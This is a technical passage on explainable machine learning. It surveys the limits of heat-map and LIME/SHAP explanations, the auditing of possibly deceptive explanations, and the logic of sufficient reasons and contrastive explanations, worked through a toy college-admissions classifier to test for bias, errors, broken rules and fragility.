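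A suspected defect is easier to confirm because someone who suspects the tag can choose images that contain it, ask for an explanation of the class it goes with, and look at the right corner of the map. Adebayo and colleagues advise developers to do this. But a developer who suspects the tag can also test it more directly, by adding it to other images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to verify their planted shortcuts. Similarly, a college that suspects C3 of bias can change the gender and hometown on an application and see whether the decision changes. Explanations would be most useful for defects that nobody suspects, but the evidence that they help is weakest for those defects.

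Part of the difficulty is choosing which predictions to explain. Even a perfect explanation of Lisa's admission would not reveal the bias in C3, because her admission is unbiased. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, give an example with film reviews. They deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from the training data, and a language model learned to treat the word as a sign of approval. Its accuracy on test reviews with the word fell to 47.5 percent, no better than guessing. In their examples, the shortcut was easy to notice, but only in explanations of reviews that contained the word.

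Fewer than 3.3 percent of the reviews contained it. Someone who read explanations of ten randomly chosen reviews would have at most a 29 percent chance of seeing a review that did, and would need to read about 90 for a 95 percent chance. Idahl and colleagues point out that earlier studies had mostly avoided this problem by showing people only instances with the defect. The husky experiment also avoided it, since snow or its absence decided every prediction. LIME's inventors had proposed a partial remedy, an algorithm that picks a small set of instances whose explanations together cover the most important features. It did better than random selection in their experiments, but it ranks features as important if they have large weights in many explanations, so a shortcut that affects few instances starts with a low priority.

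### Heat maps that highlight whatever stands out

The false alarms over the hospital tag suggest that a heat map may highlight something merely because it is conspicuous. This would cast doubt on some well-known successes. In 2019, for example, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that heat maps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common on one class of picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the heat maps would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

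One experiment used three versions of a data set of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. The first had a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, which made the watermark informative. The second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on every kind of test picture.

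Clark and colleagues found that heat maps revealed little about whether a network relied on a watermark. They tested five attribution methods, including Gradient SHAP, a variant of SHAP for neural networks. With every method and all three kinds of network, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this measure, while whether the network had learned from informative or balanced watermarks accounted for only 2 to 3 percent. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave similar results.

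The researchers also reversed the numerical coding of the colours, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values. The pictures were the same and the networks classified them equally well, but with Gradient SHAP and one other method, the watermark now lowered the importance assigned to the area it covered. They got similar results in a second experiment when they lightened or darkened pictures of animals and vehicles.

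Some of the importance given to the watermark may have been justified. Networks that had never seen a watermark scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had one, so the watermark did affect their answers. This objection is weaker for the networks trained with balanced watermarks, whose accuracy hardly changed, although even they may have used the watermark to work out what the picture looked like underneath. Clark and colleagues also used only one type of network and each method's default settings, and they did not test LIME or Anchors. For tables, LIME has been proved to give zero weight, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the classifier never uses, so the result may not carry over to LIME. The result still weakens the case for treating a highlighted shortcut in a picture as proof that the network relies on it.

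### How people read explanations of a biased loan model

Most of these experiments used images, but decisions about loans or admissions usually rely on tabular data. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied how 818 people, most with little knowledge of machine learning, read explanations of a biased loan model. The model used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex, and in a test it approved 24 percent of men but only 1.4 percent of women. Each participant saw seven decisions with one type of display and answered questions about how the model worked, whether it was biased and how much they trusted it.

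Six of the displays imitated existing tools, including LIME, SHAP and Anchors. The researchers standardised the order of the features and their contributions, so this part of the study tested how well each display communicates a defect, not whether the method behind it would have found one. The average score for perceived bias was 15.0 with one of the two SHAP displays, 14.2 with LIME and 11.9 with Anchors. It was lowest, at 10.5, with a set of graphs that show how the output changes with each feature. Participants understood the model best with LIME and worst with Anchors. Those who understood it better tended to see more bias and to trust the model less.

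In two further experiments, Kaufman and colleagues found that replacing the biased model with a fairer one lowered perceived bias by 0.33 standard deviations, while keeping the biased model but making its display less revealing lowered it by 0.27. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used somewhat different displays, but it suggests that a lender could make a biased model look fairer almost as effectively by redesigning the explanation as by reducing the bias.

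Perceived bias is also an imperfect measure of detection. Some participants thought that even the fairer model discriminated, because age and sex were among its inputs. One of the seven scenarios showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex and received different decisions. Like Scott and Nancy, this pair proves the bias without any explanation, so some participants may have detected it from the decisions alone.

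### Auditing explanations without access to the model

All these experiments assume that whoever produces the explanations is honest. A company that screens job applications with a biased classifier has a reason to publish explanations that make the classifier look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study whether an outside auditor could detect such deception. In their setting, the auditor receives a random sample of inputs from the population, with the classifier's decision and the company's explanation for each. The auditor cannot look inside the classifier or choose the inputs.

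They treat an explanation of an input x as a region R around x paired with a simple classifier g that is supposed to match the real one within R. An anchor fits this description well, since its rule defines R and g gives the same answer everywhere in R. An explanation is acceptable if g and the real classifier disagree on less than a share γ of the population within R. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the company's explanations fail this test.

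To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region. Suppose the company explains Bob's admission with the rule "good GPA and male". In C3, if every type of applicant is equally common, the rule covers a quarter of them, so a sample of 100 would contain about 25 who could contradict it. But a rule that fixed 20 independent yes-or-no features, each split evenly, would cover about one applicant in a million, and the auditor would probably never see another applicant it covers.

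Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg make this precise for data with at least one continuous feature. Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation covers, and let ε be the larger of two error margins, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share of bad explanations. They prove that for every auditing procedure there is a classifier and a set of anchor-like explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the sample size n satisfies

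n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also describe a procedure that succeeds with a sample whose size grows in proportion to 1/λ. For small error margins, the number of inputs needed therefore rises roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that each explanation covers. The lower bound concerns the worst case, and the constants in its proof are small. If λ is one in a billion and the margins are 0.01, those constants guarantee only that about 74,000 inputs are too few.

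Such small regions can arise even with a simple classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a ball around it must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the data it covers or cover at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all the data. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion. They expect explanations of images to be similarly local, but consider anchors large enough to audit when the data are tables with few features. The analysis excludes SHAP because its scores don't come with a region or a simple classifier to check.

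If the regions are too small, the auditor cannot rule out that the company made the explanations up. Even if they are large enough, passing the audit shows only that the explanations mostly match the classifier. For example, if C3 had five alternative conditions instead of three, the rule "good GPA" would pass an audit with γ set at 5 percent even though it hides the role of gender and hometown. The bound also doesn't apply to an auditor who can submit invented applications. That auditor could test as many inputs from one region as needed, or ignore the explanations and change only the applicant's gender.

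The recipient of an honest explanation may still not know how far it applies. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that someone advised to save more before reapplying for a loan will assume that the advice remains valid if she saves even more or grows two years older. With a complicated classifier this may be false, and she cannot tell from the explanation. They propose that lenders add a card stating which other changes would leave the advice valid and which might not. The lender writes the card, so the recipient has to trust the lender. Without that trust, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no way forward except an independent auditor with more access to the model, perhaps to its full specification or even its training data.

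## Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A logic-based explanation applies to an exactly defined set of inputs. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantee the prediction, and a contrastive explanation is a set of features that could reverse the prediction if changed together.

### The two definitions

Let F be the set of all features, v the instance and κ(v) its prediction. A set of features X is sufficient if every input that shares the instance's values on X gets the same prediction:

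∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

A set of features Y is contrastive if some input that differs from the instance only on Y gets another prediction:

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", and in both formulas x ranges over the whole input space. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, calls sets that meet these conditions weak explanations, which may contain superfluous features. The set of all Bob's features, for example, is sufficient only because no other input shares all his values.

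A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature, and a contrastive explanation is a contrastive set that stops being contrastive if it loses any feature. It is enough to test the removal of each feature separately, because removing more features cannot make an insufficient set sufficient or a non-contrastive set contrastive.

Every feature in a contrastive explanation has to change for the prediction to flip. If one could keep its value, the others would form a smaller contrastive set. For yes-or-no features, this determines the changed input completely. For a feature such as income, the explanation guarantees only that some other income would reverse the decision, not which one. A counterfactual explanation usually gives the new values too. Marques-Silva notes that contrastive and counterfactual explanations can differ, although some papers use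 the terms interchangeably.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

A minimal set in this sense is not necessarily the smallest one. Shih and colleagues describe another admissions classifier, whose features are work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and a good GPA. An applicant with all four has three sufficient reasons: work experience and GPA; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and GPA. Removing any feature from any of these sets makes it insufficient, but the first set has two features and the others have three. Shih and colleagues use the phrase "smallest subset" in their introduction, but their formal definition only requires that no proper subset is also sufficient.

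Having the fewest features is a stricter requirement because a set must be compared with every other sufficient set, including those with quite different features. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons, only two of which had the minimum length of nine votes. A method that returned only the shortest explanations would omit the other 28.

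### Explanations for Bob, Lisa and Scott

C3 admits an applicant if G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R) is true, and Bob meets every condition except the exam. Every sufficient set for his admission must contain G, since C3 refuses anyone with poor grades. G alone is not enough, because Nancy has good grades and C3 refuses her. Adding Bob's failed exam to the set doesn't guarantee admission, so the set also needs M or R. His sufficient reasons are therefore {G, M} and {G, R}.

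Changing his good GPA alone would reverse his admission, so {G} is a contrastive explanation. If his GPA stays good, reversing the decision requires changing every other feature that could get him admitted. He has already failed the exam, so only his gender and hometown remain. Both must change, which makes {M, R} the other contrastive explanation. A search for the contrastive explanation with the fewest features would return only {G} and omit both protected features.

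The same reasoning gives the explanations for the other applicants:

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | admit | {G, M}, {G, R} | {G}, {M, R} |
| Lisa | admit | {G, E}, {G, R} | {G}, {E, R} |
| Scott | admit | {G, M} | {G}, {M} |
| Nancy | refuse | {E, M, R} | {E}, {M}, {R} |

Each letter stands for a feature with the applicant's actual value. So Nancy's sufficient reason is that she failed the exam, is not male and does not come from a rich hometown.

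### How each family determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with every member of the family. It is minimal if removing any element would leave it sharing nothing with some member. Bob's sufficient reasons are {G, M} and {G, R}. G alone hits both, and a hitting set without G must contain both M and R. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {G} and {M, R}, which are Bob's contrastive explanations. In the other direction, a set that hits both {G} and {M, R} must contain G and either M or R, so the minimal hitting sets are the sufficient reasons {G, M} and {G, R}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this duality holds for any instance.

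A set Y is contrastive exactly when the remaining features, F \ Y, are not sufficient. By definition, both conditions mean that some input matches the instance on F \ Y but gets a different prediction. For Bob, 6 of the 16 possible sets of features are sufficient, so the complements of the other 10 are contrastive.

Suppose that Y shares no feature with some sufficient reason X. Then F \ Y contains all of X, so F \ Y is sufficient and Y is not contrastive. Now suppose that Y shares a feature with every sufficient reason. Then F \ Y contains no sufficient reason. Every sufficient set contains a sufficient reason, which we can find by removing features until removing any other would make the set insufficient. So F \ Y is not sufficient, and Y is contrastive.

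The contrastive sets are thus exactly the hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the minimal ones are the contrastive explanations. Exchanging "sufficient" and "contrastive" throughout the argument proves the other half. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) uses a similar argument to prove a more general result that also covers instances with missing values.

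One complete family is therefore enough to compute the other. The duality also helps with the stronger notion of smallness. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), a hitting set with the fewest elements, taken over all the contrastive explanations, is a sufficient reason with the fewest features.

A single prediction can have many sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues computed all of them for thousands of predictions from six data sets, using classifiers that combine many small decision trees. The average number of sufficient reasons per prediction ranged from 1.8 on the *Lending* data to 59.2 on the *German* data, so someone who receives one sufficient reason on the *German* data has typically seen one of dozens. The average number of contrastive explanations ranged from 2.0 to 66.8. They tended to be smaller than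 the sufficient reasons, and many contained a single feature.

The number of sufficient reasons can also differ greatly from the number of contrastive explanations. For example, suppose a classifier has 20 pairs of yes-or-no features and outputs yes when at least one feature in each pair is present. For an instance with all 40 features present, each sufficient reason picks one feature from every pair, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sufficient reasons. There are only 20 contrastive explanations, one for each pair.

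### The origin in fault diagnosis

The duality comes from research on diagnosing faulty devices. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts from a logical description of how a device behaves when all its components work. If the device's actual behaviour contradicts this description, at least one component must be faulty. The paper defines a conflict set as a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observed behaviour, and a diagnosis as a minimal set of components that removes the contradiction if they are assumed to be faulty.

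Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits. It contains two exclusive-or gates, two and-gates and one or-gate. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the sum bit should be 0 and the carry bit 1, but the circuit outputs 1 and 0. If both exclusive-or gates worked, the sum bit would be right, so these two gates form a conflict set. The first exclusive-or gate, the second and-gate and the or-gate form another, because the carry bit would be right if all three worked. There are three diagnoses: the first exclusive-or gate is faulty, which accounts for both errors; the second exclusive-or gate and the second and-gate are faulty; or the second exclusive-or gate and the or-gate are faulty. These are the minimal hitting sets of the two conflict sets, and Reiter proved that diagnoses always have this form.

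For a classifier, "this feature keeps its value" replaces "this component works", and the assumption that the prediction is different replaces the faulty output. Bob's four feature values and a refusal together contradict the formula for C3. Of the four values, G and M are enough for the contradiction, so they correspond to a conflict set. Giving up the values of M and R removes the contradiction, so M and R correspond to a diagnosis. Ignatiev and colleagues derived their theorem from Reiter's in this way, using the terms "minimal unsatisfiable subset" and "minimal correction subset" from research on contradictory formulas.

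The mathematics of diagnosis also applies to classifiers, but the notion of a fault does not. A diagnosis of the adder identifies gates that may be broken, whereas {M, R} identifies features of Bob, and C3 might be working exactly as its designers intended.

### Two groups, two vocabularies

Two groups arrived at sufficient reasons independently. In 2018, Shih and colleagues introduced them as PI-explanations. PI stands for prime implicant, an older term in logic for a minimal combination of values that makes a formula true. C3 has three prime implicants for admission: G ∧ E, G ∧ M and G ∧ R. Bob satisfies the last two, which are his sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues translated two-class classifiers into diagrams that make these explanations easier to find. Darwiche and Hirth later adopted the name "sufficient reason".

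Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva introduced the same idea as an abductive explanation, or AXp, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), which appeared at a conference in early 2019. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are that particular features have the instance's values. They allowed any number of classes and used solvers to answer questions about the classifier. Marques-Silva considers the two definitions equivalent and says that "abductive explanation" is now the more common term. Some researchers mix the vocabularies. For example, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) pairs "sufficient reasons" with "contrastive explanations".

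The difference is larger for contrastive explanations, or CXps. Marques-Silva defines them directly, by requiring that an input with another prediction exists. According to him, Darwiche and a co-author relate them to prime implicates of a translated form of the classifier. A prime implicate is a minimal "or" statement that follows from a formula. Marques-Silva stresses that contrastive explanations are not prime implicates of the classifier itself, as Bob's case shows. C3's formula implies E ∨ M ∨ R, but not M ∨ R, since an applicant could get in through the exam. Yet {M, R} is one of Bob's contrastive explanations. M ∨ R follows from a narrower formula that describes only the reasons that apply to Bob.

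With more than two classes, one also has to specify the alternative class. Suppose a college admits applicants who have good grades (G) and passed the exam (E), puts those who meet one condition on a waiting list, and refuses the rest. For an applicant who meets both, changing either G or E alters the decision, so {G} and {E} are the contrastive explanations. Both must change for the college to refuse the applicant. Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation with a chosen alternative "targeted", and note that their duality theorem doesn't cover it. Here the only sufficient reason is {G, E}. Its minimal hitting sets are {G} and {E}, but the targeted explanation for refusal is {G, E}.

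### Relevant features, necessary features and the complete reason

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason. G, M and R are relevant to Bob's admission, and E is not. For Lisa, E is relevant and M is not. A feature that is irrelevant to one decision may therefore be relevant to another decision by the same classifier.

An earlier overview by Marques-Silva, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), notes that one can equally define a relevant feature as one that occurs in at least one contrastive explanation. To see why, take a feature i in a sufficient reason X. Without i, X no longer forces the prediction, so some input that matches the instance on the rest of X gets another prediction. The features that differ between this input and the instance form a contrastive set. Any contrastive explanation within that set must include i,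 since otherwise all of X would keep its values and the prediction could not change. A similar argument proves the converse.

A feature is necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason. By the duality, it then forms a contrastive explanation by itself. G is necessary for Bob and Lisa, while both G and M are necessary for Scott. For yes-or-no features, Darwiche and Hirth prove that changing one necessary feature and nothing else always reverses the decision, but changing several may not. In one of their examples, a classifier outputs yes for an instance with X, Y and Z present, and all three are necessary. It also outputs yes when only Z is present, so removing X changes the decision to no, and then removing Y changes it back to yes.

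Marques-Silva calls a feature AXp-necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason, and CXp-necessary if it occurs in every contrastive explanation. An applicant to C3 who has poor grades, failed the exam, is female and does not come from a rich hometown has two sufficient reasons for her refusal, {G} and {E, M, R}. Her contrastive explanations are {G, E}, {G, M} and {G, R}. G is CXp-necessary because she cannot get in without improving her grades. It isn't AXp-necessary, because {E, M, R} would keep her out even with good grades.

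The complete reason for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". Bob's is

(G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R) = G ∧ (M ∨ R)

Lisa's complete reason is G ∧ (E ∨ R), and Scott's is G ∧ M. Darwiche and Hirth prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons, so combining them into one formula loses no information. The shorter form of Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), is the narrower formula that implies M ∨ R. It also shows his contrastive explanations, since making either G or M ∨ R false makes the whole formula false. A complete reason can also be far shorter than a list of sufficient reasons. In the example with 20 pairs of features, it represents more than a million sufficient reasons with only 40 feature symbols.

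Darwiche and Hirth use "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. By this standard, C3 admitted Scott because he has good grades and is male. No such statement applies to Bob, since "good grades and male" and "good grades and a rich hometown" are each sufficient for the decision about him.

### One instance and the whole input space

A sufficient reason is computed for one instance but applies to many inputs. {G, M} covers all four types of male applicant with good grades, including Scott. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two decisions with a common sufficient reason must be the same, so Scott can rely on an explanation computed for Bob. A contrastive explanation combines two claims. {M, R} means that changing both Bob's gender and hometown would reverse his admission, and that changing only one would not.

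Marques-Silva calls these explanations "localized", meaning that the instance determines which statement one computes, but the statement holds across the input space. LIME's explanation is local in a different sense, and its linear formula can be wrong even about the inputs LIME fitted it to, as it was about Nancy. The definition of a sufficient reason does not depend on a distance or kernel width, and any input that satisfies the reason but gets another prediction refutes it, however far that input is from the instance.

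A sufficient reason still doesn't describe the whole classifier. Bob's complete reason covers six of the seven types of applicant that C3 admits. The seventh is a woman with good grades who passed the exam and doesn't come from a rich hometown. C3 admits her for a reason that doesn't apply to Bob, so explaining his admission cannot reveal it.

The definitions also do not depend on how common each input is. "Good GPA" may qualify as an explanation of Bob's admission under Anchors if few applicants with good grades failed the exam. His sufficient reasons would still be {G, M} and {G, R}, because one possible applicant like Nancy is enough to show that good grades do not guarantee admission.

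## Using logic to answer questions about defects and their causes

Forbidden dependence, a wrong prediction, a broken rule and fragility can each be expressed as a question about the classifier's formula. One can answer some of these questions directly with sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations. For others, one writes a formula that is true of exactly the inputs with the defect and uses a solver to check whether any such input exists. All the answers concern how the output depends on the input.

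### Testing a decision for bias

A decision is biased if changing only protected features could reverse it. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

To see why, suppose that some sufficient reason contains no protected feature. Changing only protected features does not change the values in that reason, and those values determine the decision, so the decision is unbiased. Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, the instance's unprotected features determine it whatever the protected ones are. These unprotected features form a sufficient set, so they must contain a sufficient reason, which has no protected features.

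Bob's sufficient reasons are {G, M} and {G, R}. Both contain a protected feature, so his admission is biased. The theorem doesn't require the reasons to share a protected feature. Bob's don't, so changing only his gender or only his hometown doesn't reveal the bias. Darwiche and Hirth express this with statements of the form "even if … because …", where the "because" part must give the complete reason for the decision after the change. C3 would admit Bob even if he did not come from a rich hometown, because he has good grades and is male. It would also admit him even if he were a woman, because he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Someone who heard only one of these statements might conclude that the changed feature is harmless.

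Lisa's sufficient reasons are {G, E} and {G, R}. The first contains no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* gives an equivalent test, under which a decision is biased exactly when it has a contrastive explanation containing only protected features. The decision about Bob is biased because {M, R} is such an explanation. The decision about Lisa is not, because her contrastive explanations, {G} and {E, R}, each include an unprotected feature. The tests agree because sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are dual, so the protected features can jointly reverse a decision exactly when they include a member of every sufficient reason.

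With these tests, a single explanation of the right kind can show whether a decision is biased, without a complete list of explanations. A contrastive explanation containing only protected features proves that the decision is biased, and a sufficient reason containing no protected features proves that it is not.

The choice of explanation still matters to the person who receives it. In the paper's running example, a lender accepts applicants who are employed and either are male or own property. Alice is employed but is not male and owns no property, so the lender rejects her. She has two contrastive explanations, her gender and her lack of property. Her gender gives her grounds to complain of bias, while her lack of property is something she could change. If the lender told her only about the property, the explanation would be correct but would conceal the defect.

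### Proving a classifier biased from an unbiased decision

Darwiche and Hirth prove in a second theorem that a classifier as a whole is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. A biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and by the first theorem every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature.

For the other direction, suppose a sufficient reason contains protected features. Every part of a sufficient reason is needed, so the values left after removing those features don't guarantee the decision, and some input that matches them gets a different one. If we change this input's protected features to the values in the reason, it satisfies the whole reason and must get the original decision. The inputs before and after this change differ only in protected features, but the classifier gives them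 different decisions.

Lisa's second reason, {G, R}, can be used to illustrate these steps. Removing R leaves only her good GPA. Nancy is the only applicant with a good GPA whom C3 refuses. If Nancy came from a rich hometown, her application would be identical to that of Heather, whom C3 admits. This pair proves that C3 is biased, and an auditor could find it from Lisa's unbiased admission without having seen either Nancy's or Heather's application.

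C3 makes only 4 biased decisions, but 8 of its 16 decisions have a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. An auditor who saw all the sufficient reasons for one randomly chosen decision would have a one in two chance of finding proof of the bias, compared with a one in four chance of picking a biased decision. An auditor who saw only {G, E} for Lisa would learn nothing about the bias.

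Darwiche and Hirth warn that some algorithms return incomplete lists of sufficient reasons. In their example, the formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) has a third prime implicant, X ∧ Y, which an algorithm may skip because the other two already represent the whole formula. For an instance with X, Y and Z all present, the sufficient reasons are {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but such an algorithm may return only {X, Z}. If Z is protected, the decision then looks biased although it isn't. If Y is protected, the list omits the evidence that the classifier is biased.

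They avoid this problem by using the complete reason, a single formula that represents all the sufficient reasons. They test a decision by replacing every unprotected feature in its complete reason with "true". If the result can still be false, the decision is biased. Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), becomes M ∨ R, which is false for a woman who doesn't come from a rich hometown, so his admission is biased. Lisa's, G ∧ (E ∨ R), becomes true whatever R is, so her admission is unbiased. They look for bias in the classifier by comparing the complete reason with a protected feature present and with it absent. For Lisa, a rich hometown reduces the formula to G, and any other hometown reduces it to G ∧ E. These formulas differ, so C3 is biased.

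### Finding every biased decision

These tests start from one decision, but an auditor may prefer to know who is affected. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, show how to describe all the biased decisions at once. Let Δ be the formula for a positive decision and let ∀X · Δ stand for the formula that is true when Δ holds both with and without the feature X. If X₁, …, Xₙ are the protected features, the positive decisions that are biased are exactly those that satisfy

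Δ ∧ ¬(∀X₁, …, Xₙ · Δ)

The second part excludes everyone who would get the same decision whatever their protected features were. Replacing Δ with ¬Δ throughout gives the biased negative decisions.

The calculation is easy if the formula consists of "or" statements joined by "and", because one can then simply delete the protected features from every statement. The formula for C3 has this form. Deleting M and R from G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R) leaves G ∧ E, which describes the applicants whom C3 admits regardless of gender and hometown. The biased admissions are the rest:

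G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R) ∧ ¬(G ∧ E) = G ∧ ¬E ∧ (M ∨ R)

Bob, Scott and Heather satisfy this formula. The same procedure for refusals gives G ∧ ¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R, which is Nancy.

One can use such a formula to answer further questions. Darwiche and Marquis apply the method to a larger admissions classifier, in which a rich hometown is the protected feature, and find six types of applicant who get in only because of where they come from. To check whether any of the six could have failed the entrance exam, they add ¬E to the formula. The result shows that some could, and that all of those have good grades and work experience.

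The dependence can also differ between positive and negative decisions. Darwiche and Marquis describe a loan classifier whose four features are whether the applicant has defaulted before, has a guarantor, owns a home and has a high income. Every approval depends on the first two features, since the classifier refuses anyone who has defaulted and has no guarantor. But it also refuses anyone with neither a home nor a high income, regardless of defaults or guarantors. An audit of only these latter refusals would show no dependence on the first two features.

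A simpler way to describe a whole classifier is to look for conditions that everyone in a class must meet. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, call such a condition a global necessary reason, and give the example that "one must be male to obtain a loan" would expose a bias. They allow conditions that join several requirements with "and", including requirements that two features be equal or different. This method would miss the bias in C3. The only such condition that all seven types of admitted applicant meet is a good GPA, because an applicant can lack any one of the other features if they have another. The refused applicants share no informative condition.

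### Wrong predictions

Suppose again that the college's policy is to admit exactly the applicants who have good grades and passed the exam. Bob's admission is then an error. His sufficient reason {G, M} shows that C3 admits every man with a good GPA, whether or not he passed the exam. Of the four types of applicant in this group, Bob and Scott failed the exam and were wrongly admitted, while the other two were admitted correctly. The reason {G, R} accounts for one more wrong admission, Heather's.

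If the policy is available as a formula, one can find all the errors by asking where it disagrees with the classifier. The wrong admissions satisfy C3 ∧ ¬(G ∧ E). This is also the formula for the biased admissions, because deleting the protected features from C3 happens to leave the policy. There are no wrong refusals. Nancy's refusal is biased, but it is correct under the policy.

Usually nobody can write down the right answer for every input, and a reviewer knows only that certain decisions are wrong. The explanations can then help to group the errors. Suppose the reviewer finds another wrong admission. If that applicant satisfies Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), at least one of Bob's sufficient reasons also applies to them, so the two errors share a reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove that otherwise no sufficient reason for the second admission applies to Bob, so the reviewer would have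 to investigate the second error separately.

Darwiche and Marquis extend sufficient reasons to groups whose members all get the same decision. For example, Bob and Scott are the men with good grades who failed the exam. {G, R} does not apply to Scott, so {G, M} is the only sufficient reason for the group. A reviewer can therefore say that C3 admitted these men because they have good grades and are male, but cannot make such a "because" statement about Bob alone.

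According to the contrastive explanations, {G} and {M, R}, C3 would have refused Bob if he had poor grades, or if he were a woman who doesn't come from a rich hometown. Neither explanation includes the exam, which should have determined the decision. They also describe changes to Bob rather than repairs to C3. If his grades were poor, C3 would correctly refuse him, but it would still admit men with good grades who failed the exam.

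### Broken rules

Some rules apply to one input at a time. To check the rule that nobody gets in without the exam, one gives the solver the formula

C3 ∧ ¬E

and asks whether any input satisfies it. If none did, the rule would hold for the whole input space. In this case the solver would return a counterexample such as Bob, with a value for every feature, and some of those values may have nothing to do with the violation.

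One can find the features that matter by treating "breaks the rule" as a separate classifier and computing a sufficient reason for its output. For Bob, the sufficient reasons are {G, E, M} and {G, E, R}. The first means that every man with good grades who failed the exam breaks the rule. It includes E because failing the exam is part of what makes Bob's admission a violation, even though E is irrelevant to the admission itself.

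Other rules compare two inputs. A classifier is monotonic if raising the value of a feature never lowers the class, as in the bank's rule about income. To search for a violation, one gives the solver two copies of the classifier's formula, one for an input a and one for an input b, and asks it to satisfy

(aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i) ∧ κ(a) = admit ∧ κ(b) = refuse

For a rule about income alone, a and b must instead agree on every other feature. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the classifier obeys the rule for every input. C3 passes this test for all four features because none of them counts against an applicant.

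Suppose that someone edits C3 so that it also refuses men who passed the exam:

G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R) ∧ ¬(E ∧ M)

Passing the exam can now hurt an applicant. The solver might return Bob, whom the edited classifier admits as he is but would refuse if he had passed. To reduce this counterexample, write a formula for the violation in terms of the other three features. Without the exam, the classifier admits applicants who satisfy G ∧ (M ∨ R). With it, the classifier admits those who satisfy G ∧ ¬M. The violation is to satisfy the first formula but not the second:

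G ∧ (M ∨ R) ∧ ¬(G ∧ ¬M) = G ∧ M

The edited classifier penalises every man with good grades for passing the exam, regardless of hometown, so the defect is not specific to Bob.

Sampling could also have found Bob, but it can prove that a rule holds only by testing every possible input. Darwiche therefore considers the ability to prove such global properties one of the main benefits of translating a classifier into a logical circuit.

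### Fragility and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a way that should not matter, so that the classifier's answer changes. To test an instance v for fragility, one asks the solver whether

∃x: d(x, v) ≤ δ ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

where d measures the distance between two inputs and δ is the largest change that counts as trivial. If d is the number of changed features, the nearest input with a different prediction is as far away as the smallest contrastive explanation is large. For Bob this distance is 1, because {G} is a contrastive explanation.

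But a change in grades is not trivial. If only some features are trivial to change, the test is whether any contrastive explanation consists entirely of those features. This is the test for bias with "trivial" in place of "protected", so by the same theorem, a decision is safe from trivial changes exactly when it has a sufficient reason that includes none of the trivial features. Suppose the college often records hometowns incorrectly. Bob would still be admitted after such a mistake because {G, M} is a sufficient reason for his admission, but Heather would not, because her only sufficient reason, {G, R}, includes her hometown. For numerical features, the query still needs a distance limit, because a contrastive explanation allows a feature to change by any amount.

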